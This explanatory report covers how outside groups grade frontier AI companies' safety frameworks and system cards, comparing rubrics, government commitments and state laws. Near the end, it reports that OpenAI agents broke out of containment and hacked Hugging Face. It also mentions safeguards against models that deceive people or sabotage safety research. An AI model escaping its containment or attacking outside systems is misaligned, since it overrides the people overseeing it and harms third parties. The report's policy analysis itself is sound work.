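# Setting grading criteria before frontier AI companies publish their safety frameworks

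## What are safety frameworks and system cards, and how are they graded?

A safety framework is an artificial intelligence (AI) company's published policy for identifying, measuring and limiting catastrophic risks from its models. A system card (some companies call it a model card) is a report that a company publishes with a model, covering the model's abilities, the tests the company ran on it and the safeguards around it. Outside groups grade these documents, and several publish scorecards that compare companies on safety.

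A grader can write the criteria before or after a company publishes its document. Writing them afterward lets the grader see what there is to grade, but it also makes it easier to choose criteria that fit a half-formed verdict. Writing them beforehand makes this harder, but the criteria may miss some of what the company writes.

### What a framework contains

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) divides a typical framework into four parts. Under risk identification, the company describes how its models could contribute to a catastrophe, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon, and sets the thresholds at which it would find the risk unacceptable. Under risk assessment, it describes the tests that should reveal dangerous abilities and how it will interpret the results. Under risk mitigation, it lists the safeguards required at each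 level of ability and the point at which it must stop training or releasing a model. Risk governance covers who makes sure that staff follow the policy and what outsiders can learn about it. Alaga and colleagues define "catastrophic" as at least 10,000 deaths or $100 billion in damage, a threshold they call somewhat arbitrary. There is no universal standard for how much risk is acceptable, so each company sets its own.

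Most frameworks centre on an if-then rule. One example is OpenAI's, quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, the research organisation that introduced the idea of such policies in 2023. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold in biology and chemistry if it can give a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat. OpenAI then promises not to release the model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. At the "Critical" threshold, the company must have safeguards even during development. Graders have to decide how much credit to give a promise that depends on words like "meaningful" and "sufficiently".

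Frameworks differ in what they cover. Of the twelve that METR compared in December 2025, all contained safeguards for released models, nine had thresholds for dangerous abilities, and eight set conditions for halting development. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), companies also differ on how often they will run tests, how wide a safety margin they leave below a threshold, and whether they might delete a dangerous model or pause work on it.

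### How a system card differs

A safety framework is a company's promise about all the models it builds while the policy is in force. A system card is a report on one model, usually published when the model is released. Cards for recent models cover a wide range of tests. According to the *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), OpenAI's card for GPT-5 includes attacks on the model by several outside teams of testers, assessments of biological risk, cybersecurity tests and checks for deception. Anthropic's card for Claude 4.5 includes evaluations tied to the company's own framework. An outsider can look in a card for evidence that the company did for that model what it had promised to do for all of them.

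Companies sometimes release a model without a system card. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* that xAI did this with Grok 4, although it had committed in its framework to share evaluation results.

Someone grading a framework asks whether the promise is adequate and firm, while someone grading a card asks whether the company ran the tests properly and whether the results support its conclusions. Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI leave cards out of their framework grades for this reason. For example, Anthropic described one kind of open-ended testing in a 2022 paper, but if its current framework doesn't mention the practice, a reader cannot tell whether the company still does it. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company with good practices but a thin policy gets a low score under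 this rule.

### From one framework to twelve

Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Later that month, sixteen companies agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), promising to publish a framework on severe risks before the next summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025. They also promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, to explain how they chose them, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Four more companies joined later.

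Most of them published at the last moment. Naver and Magic published in the summer of 2024, and the other seven first editions came out between 3 and 17 February 2025, according to the dates Zhu (2026) collected in *Silent Revision* for every public version of every framework. By November of that year, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report 2025*, counted at least twelve companies with frameworks, more than double the number at the start of the year. The twelve are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Naver and Magic, plus the seven that first published in February 2025: xAI, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, NVIDIA, Cohere and G42. Six other signatories, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had published nothing when METR drew up its index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs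 on its devices.

The twelve companies have revised their frameworks. California and the European Union now attach legal duties to frameworks, and five of the largest developers issued new or fuller versions as the deadlines approached, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, five of them from 2026. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was working on another revision of its own framework.

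Each new version of a framework has its own publication date, so grading criteria can be set before one version but after another. Criteria dated December 2025, for example, come after version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy and before version 3.0. Companies also replace files without changing the version label. Zhu found nine such replacements, including one in which Meta changed the scope of its whole framework. Graders therefore need a copy of the file as well as its version number to identify the text they graded.

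### The six choices inside a grade

A rubric is the full set of rules for a grade. Its indicators are the items that receive their own score or inform a grade. For each indicator, the grader must decide what earns a high or low score and how much weight the indicator gets. The grader must also decide which documents count as evidence, the cutoff date for that evidence, who does the scoring, and how to combine scores from several people and many indicators into one result.

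The combination is usually a weighted average. If a framework earns the score s₁ on an indicator with weight w₁, s₂ on one with weight w₂, and so on up to n, the overall score is

S = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Published rubrics differ widely in their criteria, weighting and grading scales. Alaga and colleagues propose seven unweighted criteria, divided into 21 indicators and graded from A to F. They leave open whether the grades should come from a survey, a panel discussion or an audit. Stelling and colleagues use 65 weighted criteria and a scale from 0 to 100%. When a company can reach the same goal in two ways, they sometimes count only the higher score. They stopped collecting evidence before Anthropic published version 3.0 of its framework, so their grade for Anthropic applies to version 2.2.

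Each choice can be made early, late or not at all. For example, suppose one of a grader's ten indicators is "The company commits to have an independent organisation test each model for dangerous abilities before release." The company then publishes a framework that includes the sentence "We will seek outside testing of our models where appropriate."

| Choice | Settled before the framework appears | Settled afterwards | Never settled |
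|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator | The grader lists outside testing among the ten indicators | The grader adds it on noticing that the company is vague about it | The grader complains about outside testing in a comment, and readers cannot tell whether it counted |
| What earns each score | A firm promise earns 100, a conditional one 50, silence 0 | The grader reads "where appropriate" and decides that conditional promises earn 0 | The grader awards 40 "on balance" |
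| Weight | Outside testing counts three times as much as any other indicator | The grader triples the weight after seeing the scores | The grader gives a letter for the overall impression |
| Evidence and cut-off | Only the framework counts, in the version online on 1 June | The grader lets in a system card that mentions an outside test | The grader uses whatever comes to hand |
| Graders | Three named people without ties to the company | The organiser picks the panel after reading the framework | Whoever is free that week does the scoring |
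| Averaging | The median of the three graders' scores, then the weighted average | The organiser works out both mean and median, then picks one | The panel talks until a grade emerges |

If the other nine indicators average 40 and all ten have equal weight, a score of 50 for the disputed sentence gives the company 41 overall. A grader who triples that sentence's weight and scores it 0 lowers the total to 30. Another who triples the weight but reads "we will seek" as a firm promise, and so scores it 100, raises the total to 55, though the company's ten words haven't changed. With 65 indicators the swing would normally be much smaller, because each one counts for less, unless the grader read every hedged sentence the same way.

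### Ex ante and ex post

Criteria are ex ante if the grader fixed and dated them before the company published the document, and ex post if the grader wrote, interpreted or weighted them after seeing it. Because a grade involves six separate choices, most real grades fall somewhere between the two.

The rubric that Alaga and colleagues published in 2024 falls between ex ante and ex post grading. Its indicators are ex ante for the seven frameworks published in February 2025, but its letter grades are loosely defined. A framework gets a B if it has "minor areas for improvement" and a C if it has "notable" ones, and a grader can't tell which is which without reading the framework. Alaga and colleagues warn that the tiers may be hard to tell apart and that many of the criteria are hard to measure objectively. Someone who applied the rubric in March 2025 would have used indicators set in advance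 but decided much of the scoring after the frameworks came out.

More detailed criteria reduce the interpretation needed after a framework is published, but they can't eliminate it. Stelling and colleagues supply a checklist for each criterion and still concede that reasonable evaluators could disagree about whether a passage satisfies it. Graders can make scores depend less on interpretation by deciding in advance, for example, that "may" and "where appropriate" earn at most half marks.

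Freezing a rulebook does not make it ex ante, because it can be frozen after the documents it covers are published. Zhu's study, which codes changes between framework versions and does not grade companies, uses a codebook with a version number and a date. Zhu froze that version after a first pass through the material, and used it to settle six questions the first pass had raised. This is a sensible way to write a codebook, and Zhu is open about it, but the codebook is dated later than every document in the study.

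### Three dates that are easy to confuse

When people say that a grader set the criteria "in advance", they may be referring to the date the grader wrote them, the date the public could see them, or the date the company could read them. Each date matters for a different problem.

A grader who writes the criteria before seeing the document cannot bend them to fit it. Publishing the criteria before the document comes out lets outsiders verify the timing, since they otherwise have only the grader's word for when the criteria were written. The date on which the company can read the criteria also matters, because a company that knows what the grader wants may improve its policy, or may only add a few sentences to satisfy the checklist.

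A grader can finish a rubric, show it to the company and publish it on different dates. For example, a grader might finish a rubric in March, watch a company publish its framework in June, and release the rubric and grades together in September. The criteria were set before the framework was published, but nobody else can verify that. If the grader had also sent the company a private draft in April, the company would have had two months to tailor its framework to the rubric without the public knowing. The grader could instead seal the rubric by publishing only its cryptographic hash in March, then releasing the rubric itself in September. A hash is a short string computed from the file that changes if anyone alters the text, so outsiders could confirm that the rubric existed in March, and the company would have had no chance to tailor its framework to it. Zhu uses such hashes to identify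 the exact framework files, and the technique would work just as well on a rubric.

### Harsh and lenient motives

Motivated grading means choosing or reading criteria, knowingly or not, so that the grade fits a verdict the grader already favours. A group that campaigns for stricter laws may grade too harshly, because bad marks make news and support its case. It may, without intending to, add an indicator that a company happens to fail. Graders may also be too generous if they depend on companies for access, money or future jobs, or if they think one company is the best of a poor field and want it to look that way. Even honest graders can be biased in either direction. A sentence such as "we will seek outside testing where appropriate" can strike one reader as a commitment and another as an escape clause, and the reader's first interpretation probably depends on what they already thought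 of the company.

A grader with ties to a company may score it leniently. SaferAI helped to write G42's framework, and Stelling and colleagues disclose this next to their results. G42 came third of the twelve companies with 24%, behind Anthropic and OpenAI. That could reflect favouritism, advice from people who knew what a good score required, or a better document. The ranking doesn't show which explanation is right, or that the score is too high. Zhu's study has a different risk of bias, because one researcher designed the codebook, held the hypothesis and ruled on the disputed cases. Zhu acknowledges this, and released the codes from before and after those rulings so that others can see which way they went.

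Setting criteria before a framework is published only partly protects against bias, because graders form views of companies as well as of documents. A grader who expects a company to hedge on outside testing can write a severe rule about hedging months before the next version appears. The rubric's date would show that the grader had not read the new version, but it would be little indication of what they thought of the previous one.

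## What happened when governments wrote the criteria first?

A grader who already has opinions about the companies can take the criteria from someone else. Between 2023 and 2025, three groups did this, using a UK list of good practices, the promises companies had made to the White House, and the commitments from the Seoul summit. The governments supplied the topics but no scale, weights or rule for how much was enough, so the graders had to write those themselves.

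### The UK's 42 practices

On 27 October 2023, a few days before the first international summit on AI safety, the UK government released a list of 42 practices for frontier AI companies. The practices were grouped into nine categories, including the security of model weights (the files that make up a trained model), reporting to governments, and "responsible capability scaling", which is roughly what a safety framework covers. Six companies released safety policies on the same day, at the government's request.

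Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues, 15 researchers in AI safety, governance and forecasting, then scored the policies against the list. A company got 2 points for a practice it met, 1 for a practice it "maybe" met and 0 for one it did not meet. At least two people independently assigned and checked each score. The group converted each company's total, out of 84, into a percentage and a letter grade. Anthropic came first with 82%. Google DeepMind and Microsoft each got 75%, OpenAI 74%, Amazon 58% and Meta 48%.

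Because the government had chosen the practices, the reviewers couldn't add one that a company they disliked would fail. They did choose the three-point scale, the equal weight of all 42 items and the letter cut-offs, which run from an A at 90% to an F below 50%. They don't say when they made these choices, but they almost certainly had both the list of practices and the policies by then, since the two became public on the same day. That timing also means that even the government's part of the rubric was not public before the documents it covered.

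The companies may have seen more than the public did. Anthropic lost most of its points on controls over input data, because it seems to have thought the government meant data from users rather than training data in general. Anthropic must have seen the heading to misread it, so the companies had probably received at least the government's headings before they wrote their answers.

Small scoring changes could have changed the grades of companies near a cut-off. Anthropic scored 82%, or about 69 points, which earned a B. Changing two verdicts from "meets" to "maybe" would have taken away two points and made it a C. Meta scored about 40 points. Two more would have put it at exactly 50%, which the published bands count as both an E and an F. The reviewers put their spreadsheet online so that readers could change the scores and see the effect on the totals.

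Some practices did little to distinguish the companies. All six met "Conduct research to advance AI safety", which the reviewers suspected the government had written too broadly, and none met the practice of inviting outsiders to examine their input data. The timing of the review had a larger effect. Only Anthropic had published a scaling policy. Google DeepMind and OpenAI lost points because theirs were still in preparation, and Microsoft lost points because it referred to OpenAI's. OpenAI published its framework less than two months after the review.

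### Thirty indicators from the White House

The White House commitments came out well before most of the evidence that graders later used. Seven companies signed them in July 2023, eight more that September, and Apple in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each a verbatim excerpt from the government's text. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its own public documents up to 31 December 2024 showed that it had done what the excerpt described, and 0 otherwise. The mean score across the 16 companies was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, and Apple lowest, at 13.3%.

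Graders still have to use judgment when indicators are quoted verbatim and scored yes or no, because the excerpts are not yes-or-no questions. Four of the 30 indicators come from a single sentence in which companies promise to empower their trust and safety teams, advance safety research, advance privacy and protect children. A company might protect children by blocking sexual abuse images or by monitoring how young children use its chatbot, and the White House did not specify which it wanted or how much.

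Wang and colleagues therefore wrote a more specific test for each indicator, working "iteratively" as they scored the companies and found where the scorers disagreed. To pass on trust and safety teams, for example, a company had to identify such a team and show that the team had enough resources or the authority to act. Only Google and Inflection passed. Adobe's research on fairness did not count as safety research. Meta argued that it had shared information by publishing material about its models, but Wang and colleagues counted only information that went beyond public disclosure. Meta did get the point for protecting children, because it worked with two child-protection organisations. Encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of abuse, but the scorers had decided to credit constructive steps even if the company also undermined them.

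These rulings are reasonable, but another team could reasonably have made different ones. None of them appears in the White House's three-page text. Scoring companies against that text required adding tests, but a grader could have written them before looking at the companies' documents. Because the scorers wrote them during scoring, what they found in the documents could influence the tests.

The tests did not remove the ambiguity either. Two members of the research team scored every item separately and agreed on 363 of the 480, or 75.6%, a figure that includes agreement by chance. They name the wording of the commitments as a core source of their disagreements. The whole team then discussed the other 117 until it agreed on a score for each.

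Wang and colleagues also had to decide which models the commitments covered. The July 2023 version applied to models more powerful than the industry's best at the time, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2, while the September version applied to models more powerful than the signing company's own best. Wang and colleagues settled on each company's flagship model as of the end of 2024. They accepted only evidence that the company itself had disclosed, not press reports or leaks. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly, so a 0 may mean that a company did the work but published nothing about it.

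The text also didn't address promises that don't apply to a company. Watermarking for AI-generated audio and images had the highest average score of any commitment, 92.2%, largely because companies that make no such models got full marks by default. Anthropic received all its watermarking points this way. Among the eight companies that do make such models, the average was 83.9%.

The abstract gives the average for model weight security as 17%, but the results section gives it as 22.9%. The difference comes from Palantir, which has three points out of three in the tables, although the introduction lists it among eleven companies with none. Counting its points gives 22.9%, and leaving them out gives 16.7%. A default like the one for watermarking would explain the three points, since Wang and colleagues note that some signatories largely don't develop models. The overall mean of 53.3% includes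 them and would otherwise be 52.7%, so the error hardly affects the main result, but the points raise Palantir's own total from 37% to 47%.

Weights made more difference than that. The commitment on public reporting has seven indicators and the one on rewards for outsiders who report flaws has two, so a plain average over indicators gives public reporting three and a half times as much influence. Wang and colleagues also publish averages that count every commitment equally, which lower the mean to 49% and put Microsoft ahead of Google. The White House had not ranked its commitments, so neither average is more faithful to the text.

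Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74.4%, while the other companies averaged 40.7%. This gap is one of the study's main findings, but it depends partly on the tests, because Wang and colleagues accepted Forum membership as evidence for two of the 30 indicators, both on information sharing. Those two indicators can account for at most 6.7 points of the almost 34-point gap, so most of it must come from elsewhere.

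### Letter grades for the Seoul commitments

The Seoul commitments were easier to check because they had a deadline, the Paris summit of February 2025. They came before the frameworks of the seven companies that first published one that month, but after the first editions from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

The Midas Project (2025), a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, graded the sixteen original signatories in its Seoul Commitment Tracker soon after the deadline. Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-, and six organisations received an F. By the group's count, ten of the sixteen had not publicly fulfilled the whole commitment, including Meta, xAI and Mistral AI. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN telecommunications agency ITU, sorts the tracker's results into six companies that fully met the commitments, four that partly met them and six that fell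 short.

The UK and Republic of Korea governments set out eight numbered commitments under three headings, with no scores or letter grades. The Midas Project assessed five "key components" instead, so it had to decide which commitments to merge or leave out. It also had to decide what separates a B- from a C. Its press release includes the grades but no explanation of how the group reached them.

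Six companies kept the whole promise, yet none got an A, so the tally and the letter grades must measure different things. Probably the tally records whether a company addressed each component, and the grade reflects how well. Giving an F to a company that published nothing by the deadline would take almost no judgement, but giving Anthropic a B- takes a great deal, and the Seoul text contains no guidance on how to make that decision.

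Even the count of companies that met the commitments depends on how strictly one reads the text. According to a note at the end of the Seoul text, it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", but the Midas Project found risk thresholds vague across all the companies. A strict grader could therefore conclude that no company had fully met the commitments, whereas the tracker counted six that had.

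Other parts of the text are so permissive that a company could hardly fail them. Companies agreed to explain "how, if at all," outsiders take part in assessing risks, so a company that involves none can comply by saying so. They also agreed to be open about how they carry out the commitments, except where this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. A grader who finds nothing on a subject has to guess whether the exception applies.

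### What the laws require

Unlike the voluntary texts, laws have an official who can decide what they mean. Laws could give graders a firmer standard if they specify what a good framework contains.

| Law or code | What a framework must cover | Who judges compliance |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Current and planned measures for assessing and reducing systemic risk | The European Commission's AI Office |
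| California, SB 53 | Use of recognised standards, independent assessment, internal governance, security of unreleased weights, response to incidents, internal use of models | The attorney general |
| New York, RAISE Act | Broadly the same subjects as in California | The attorney general |
| Illinois, SB 315 | How the company manages catastrophic risks | Independent auditors every year, and the attorney general |

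The EU Code is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. METR (2025) wrote an example framework that marks which passages derive from the Code and which from California's law. The Code asks for only a "high-level description" of a company's measures, which METR takes to include how the company will carry out five further commitments on assessing and reducing risk. But signatories also promise a "state-of-the-art" framework, which METR reads as a duty to meet and exceed best practice. On that reading, a framework that satisfied the Code in 2025 could fall short a year later, even if neither document had changed, because other companies had improved their frameworks.

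The AI Act, as the EU passed it in 2024, lets the Commission fine developers of general-purpose models from August 2026. By early December the Commission did not appear to have fined any developer over a safety framework or published a verdict on one.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* lists most of the subjects in the table, and National Law Review adds the company's internal use of its own models. Companies must review their frameworks every year and, before releasing a model, publish a transparency report with the results of their catastrophic risk assessments. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The law counts an incident as catastrophic at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, far below the threshold in Alaga and colleagues' rubric, so a framework could cover every catastrophe in the rubric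 and still leave out some that the law covers.

SB 53 specifies which subjects a safety framework must cover but leaves most of the content to the companies. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the state as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving public bodies the power to verify what they claim. As of November 2026, California had not yet decided how detailed a framework should be, so a grader can't look up whether one general paragraph on the security of model weights is enough. The definitions may also change. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the state's technology department can recommend changes to terms such as "frontier model", which help determine who must comply.

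An independent auditor might have filled in some of the detail. An earlier version of SB 53 required audits from 2030, but legislators dropped them to address opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. New York's legislature passed a similar requirement in the RAISE Act, but it was removed during months of negotiation under heavy industry influence, according to *Show Your Work* (2026) from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights.

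Illinois kept the audit requirement in SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. The law goes further than California's and New York's by requiring an audit every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Auditors must have expertise in the safety of frontier models and no financial conflicts of interest. They will judge whether the company has substantially complied with the law and examine its internal controls, and the company must publish a summary and a redacted version of their report, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The law takes effect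 in January 2027, but the framework and audit duties start in January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

Even then, the auditors will check companies largely against standards that the companies wrote themselves. These criteria are ex ante, since each company publishes them before the year being audited. But suppose one company promises to test its models every month and tests them ten times in a year, while another promises to test "as appropriate" and tests twice. The first company has broken its promise, although it tested more often, and the second has arguably kept its promise. An auditor's report could show that a company does what its framework promises, but an outside grader would still have to judge whether the promise was any good.

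### The first dispute under SB 53

The closest thing to a public verdict under any of these laws is an accusation from February 2026. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that its chief executive, Sam Altman, said was the first to reach the "High" category for cybersecurity in the company's framework. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking that framework, and with it SB 53. At the "High" level, the framework requires special safeguards against a model that deceives people or sabotages safety research, and the Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before the release.

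OpenAI denied the breach but conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". It had tried to clarify the wording in the model's system card, which says the safeguards are necessary only when high cyber ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. OpenAI believes the model lacks this autonomy, but admits that it has no definitive way to measure autonomy and relies on proxy tests. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and did not find them ambiguous.

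OpenAI wrote the rule before the model came out, but published its reading of the rule together with the model. A grader who decides what "where appropriate" means after seeing a framework creates the same problem, except that OpenAI had an interest in the lenient reading. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified the wording before the release. That would have removed the suspicion that OpenAI chose a reading its new model could pass, though the clarified rule might still not have been strict enough.

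The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, and no public action over the model appears to have followed by early December. Later in the year, OpenAI agents broke out of their containment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. California considered that the incident did not meet the law's threshold for reporting, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). State senator Scott Wiener, the law's author, thinks Governor Gavin Newsom was wrong to veto an earlier, broader bill. *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (CBS News, 2026) reported that California's attorney general and a state senator have since introduced another bill, which would slow AI development and tighten the management of its risks. Anyone who adopts SB 53 as a fixed standard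 will need to record which version they used.

### How much the governments fixed

The governments made about one of the six choices that go into a grade. They chose the subjects of the indicators, and the public saw the UK's subjects only when it saw the companies' policies. The White House and Seoul texts came out before most of what companies published in response. In all three gradings, the governments left open what earned a point, the weights, the method of averaging and the choice of scorers. The Seoul deadline is the clearest exception, because anyone could see whether a company had published a framework by then.

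Borrowing a government's list still has some value because it stops a grader from adding an indicator to catch one company or dropping one to spare another. But the grader chooses which government's list to borrow, and can choose after seeing how the companies would score on it.

The UK review and the White House study scored the same six large companies fourteen months apart, using different lists, scales and graders. Both put Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI above Amazon and Meta. This is some evidence that the rough order comes from the companies' documents and not from the graders' choices, although both teams knew the companies' reputations and the two lists overlapped. The scores were less stable than the order. Meta got 48% in the UK review, an F on that review's scale, and 67% in the White House study. Part of that rise may be real, because Meta had more than a year to publish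 more, but the two rubrics differ too much to tell how much.

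## How do SaferAI, the Future of Life Institute and AI Lab Watch set their criteria?

Graders who borrow a government's list still have to write most of the rubric. Other groups have written the whole rubric themselves, based on their own view of what a careful company would do. Alaga and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, published a rubric for others to use in September 2024, five months before the Seoul deadline. SaferAI, the Future of Life Institute and the website AI Lab Watch wrote criteria and also used them to grade companies.

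### A rubric without grades

The GovAI rubric uses seven criteria and 21 indicators to assess whether a framework would work if the company followed it, whether the company will follow it, and whether outsiders can check.

| Criterion | What the grader decides | Indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Credibility | How likely the framework is to keep risk acceptable if the company follows it | Causal pathways, empirical evidence, expert opinion |
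| Robustness | Whether it allows for uncertainty | Safety margins, redundancies, stress testing, revisions |
| Feasibility | How hard the commitments are to meet | Difficulty, competence, resources |
| Compliance | How likely the company is to keep them | Ownership, incentives, monitoring, oversight |
| Empowerment | Whether the staff responsible are able to act | Access to resources, autonomy |
| Transparency | Whether outsiders can understand the commitments and the reasons for them | Clarity, comprehensiveness, rationales |
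| External scrutiny | Whether third parties examine the framework | Expert review, implementation audits |

Credibility is probably the hardest of these to grade, because Alaga and colleagues don't want graders to measure it against current practice. They suggest that the ideal framework might forbid training any frontier model until someone can formally verify that it is safe. A company could therefore copy every best practice in the industry and still deserve a low grade. Graders have to judge, with little evidence, what would prevent a catastrophe.

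Each grade, from A to F including E, combines three judgements: how fully the framework satisfies the criterion, how much room it has to improve, and whether the company's effort matches the stakes. These judgements can point to different grades, and the rubric has no rule for choosing between them. For example, a framework might mostly satisfy a criterion (B-level) while the effort behind it falls just short of what the stakes warrant (C-level).

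Alaga and colleagues suggest three ways to produce the grades. The cheapest is a survey in which independent experts, ideally more than 20, grade each criterion and explain their reasons. The organiser then reports the average grade and how much the grades varied. A Delphi study begins with the same survey, but participants then see the group's grades and anonymous summaries of its reasons, discuss them in a workshop, and can change their answers. The discussion can spread good arguments, but the process takes longer, and participants may move towards the most prominent expert's view instead of the best-argued one. In an audit, which requires the company's cooperation, a small team reviews confidential documents and interviews staff, usually after signing non-disclosure agreements.

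The method would probably affect the grades. Two of the compliance indicators are whether staff have incentives to follow the framework and whether the company monitors them. An auditor could find out, but someone filling in a survey from public documents would often have to guess.

Alaga and colleagues leave their criteria loose partly on purpose. They think it may be difficult to specify precisely what a high-quality framework contains, so they leave room for expertise that is hard to put into words. They accept that few people have the knowledge to apply some of the criteria.

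They also left out weights, though they doubt that the criteria are equally important. A framework with an F for credibility and robustness and an A for everything else would not deserve praise, so they advise against a single overall grade. They expect readers to average the letters anyway, and in a footnote they sketch a formula for anyone who wants a total:

overall score = (w₁ × effectiveness) × (w₂ × adherence) × (w₃ × assurance)

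Here effectiveness covers credibility and robustness, adherence covers the next three criteria, and assurance covers the last two. A low score in any group lowers the result more when the scores are multiplied than when they are added. With scores out of 5 and equal weights, a company with scores of 1, 5 and 5 gets 25, while a company with 3 in every group gets 27, even though its scores have a lower sum. The weights in this formula don't affect the ranking, because they multiply every company's result by the same number, w₁w₂w₃. To make effectiveness count for more, a grader would have to use the weights as exponents.

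The paper includes a table of sample grades for five hypothetical frameworks. Stelling and colleagues describe the rubric as a proposal that had not yet been applied, and nobody appears to have used it since to publish grades for real companies. Its date is the most clearly established of any set of criteria for frameworks, but without such grades we can't tell whether setting the criteria early made any difference.

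### Criteria from aviation and nuclear power

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI thought companies couldn't tell from headings such as "robustness" what would satisfy a grader, so they used 65 much narrower criteria. They took these from a February 2025 paper that adapts risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power to AI. Three of that paper's authors also worked on the grading.

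SaferAI's criteria check whether a framework contains each part of a risk management process and whether anyone independent oversees them. In this process, a company first decides the most risk it will accept. It then chooses measurable signs that a model is approaching that level and sets a minimum strength of safeguards for each one. If it can't reach that minimum, it stops developing or releasing the model.

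Stelling and colleagues deliberately set the standard well above current practice. They reason that regulators and investors may expect AI companies to offer the same assurance as other dangerous industries, so they scored the frameworks against that standard rather than against the best AI company. The median score of 18% therefore reflects the high standard as well as the quality of the frameworks.

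A standard from outside the AI industry helps guard against motivated grading, because nobody wrote nuclear safety rules with xAI or Meta in mind. The protection is incomplete, because someone still had to decide which nuclear and aviation practices matter for AI and turn them into checklists. SaferAI had published its first ratings of AI companies in October 2024, so its researchers almost certainly had opinions about several companies by the time they wrote the 65 criteria.

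SaferAI divides its criteria into four equally weighted parts: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them (which covers security and safeguards), and governance. Within each part, its researchers set the weights by their own assessment of what matters for managing risk. They publish the weights but don't date them in their account of the method.

SaferAI mostly checks whether a company has made a commitment, not whether the commitment is good. A company could earn a high score for defining thresholds even if it set them so high that a dangerous model would not reach them. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this and say that judging quality would require internal documents and data on how safeguards perform. Checking only for commitments makes their criteria easier to set in advance than GovAI's, because it is easier to find a threshold in a document than to decide whether it would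 prevent a disaster. They expect frameworks that score well on their 65 criteria to also do well on broader rubrics such as GovAI's, but this can't be tested without GovAI grades for real frameworks.

They also limited the evidence to frameworks partly for fairness. Large companies publish many more papers and system cards than small ones, so counting those documents could reward companies for publishing more.

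### From a checklist to a score

A SaferAI score can be 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. The scores are closer together at the ends because the researchers think it takes more precision to distinguish a framework that doesn't mention a criterion from one that barely mentions it than to distinguish two middling answers. Each score has a written description. At 25%, the framework partially addresses the criterion, with limited information. At 50%, it addresses the criterion moderately, with important gaps, and at 75% only minor gaps remain.

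One criterion is that a company must define, at least in words, its risk tolerance, which is the most risk it is willing to accept. To satisfy the checklist, the framework must state this limit clearly and explicitly for each kind of risk. The limit could be, for example, an amount of economic damage for cyberattacks or a number of deaths for biological weapons, but a scenario is also enough.

Amazon's framework has no explicit risk tolerance, but it describes "Critical Capability Thresholds", levels of ability that could cause "severe public safety risks". For weapons, the threshold is a model that would let a non-expert reliably produce and deploy a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. SaferAI's scorer treated this as an implicit tolerance and gave it 25%. In the written reasons, the scorer quoted the passages and advised Amazon to state, separately from the thresholds,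 the maximum risk it will accept, ideally as a probability and a severity.

Meta got 75% on the same criterion because it lists catastrophic outcomes that it must strive to prevent in each area. OpenAI and xAI got 50%. Google DeepMind got 10% because it referred to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining the terms and set no explicit limit on misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend). SaferAI publishes its reasons, which allows a reader to object that Amazon did not define "severe" either.

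Amazon's 25% then passes through several averages:

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerance is defined | Average of 25% for words, 0% for partly numerical and 0% for fully numerical | 8% |
| Setting a tolerance | 80% of the weight on the line above, 20% on the process for choosing the tolerance, which got 0% | 7% |
| Risk analysis | 35% of the weight on the line above, 65% on thresholds and related rules, which got 22% | 16% |
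| Overall | Average of 16% with the other three parts, which got 11%, 23% and 22% | 18% |

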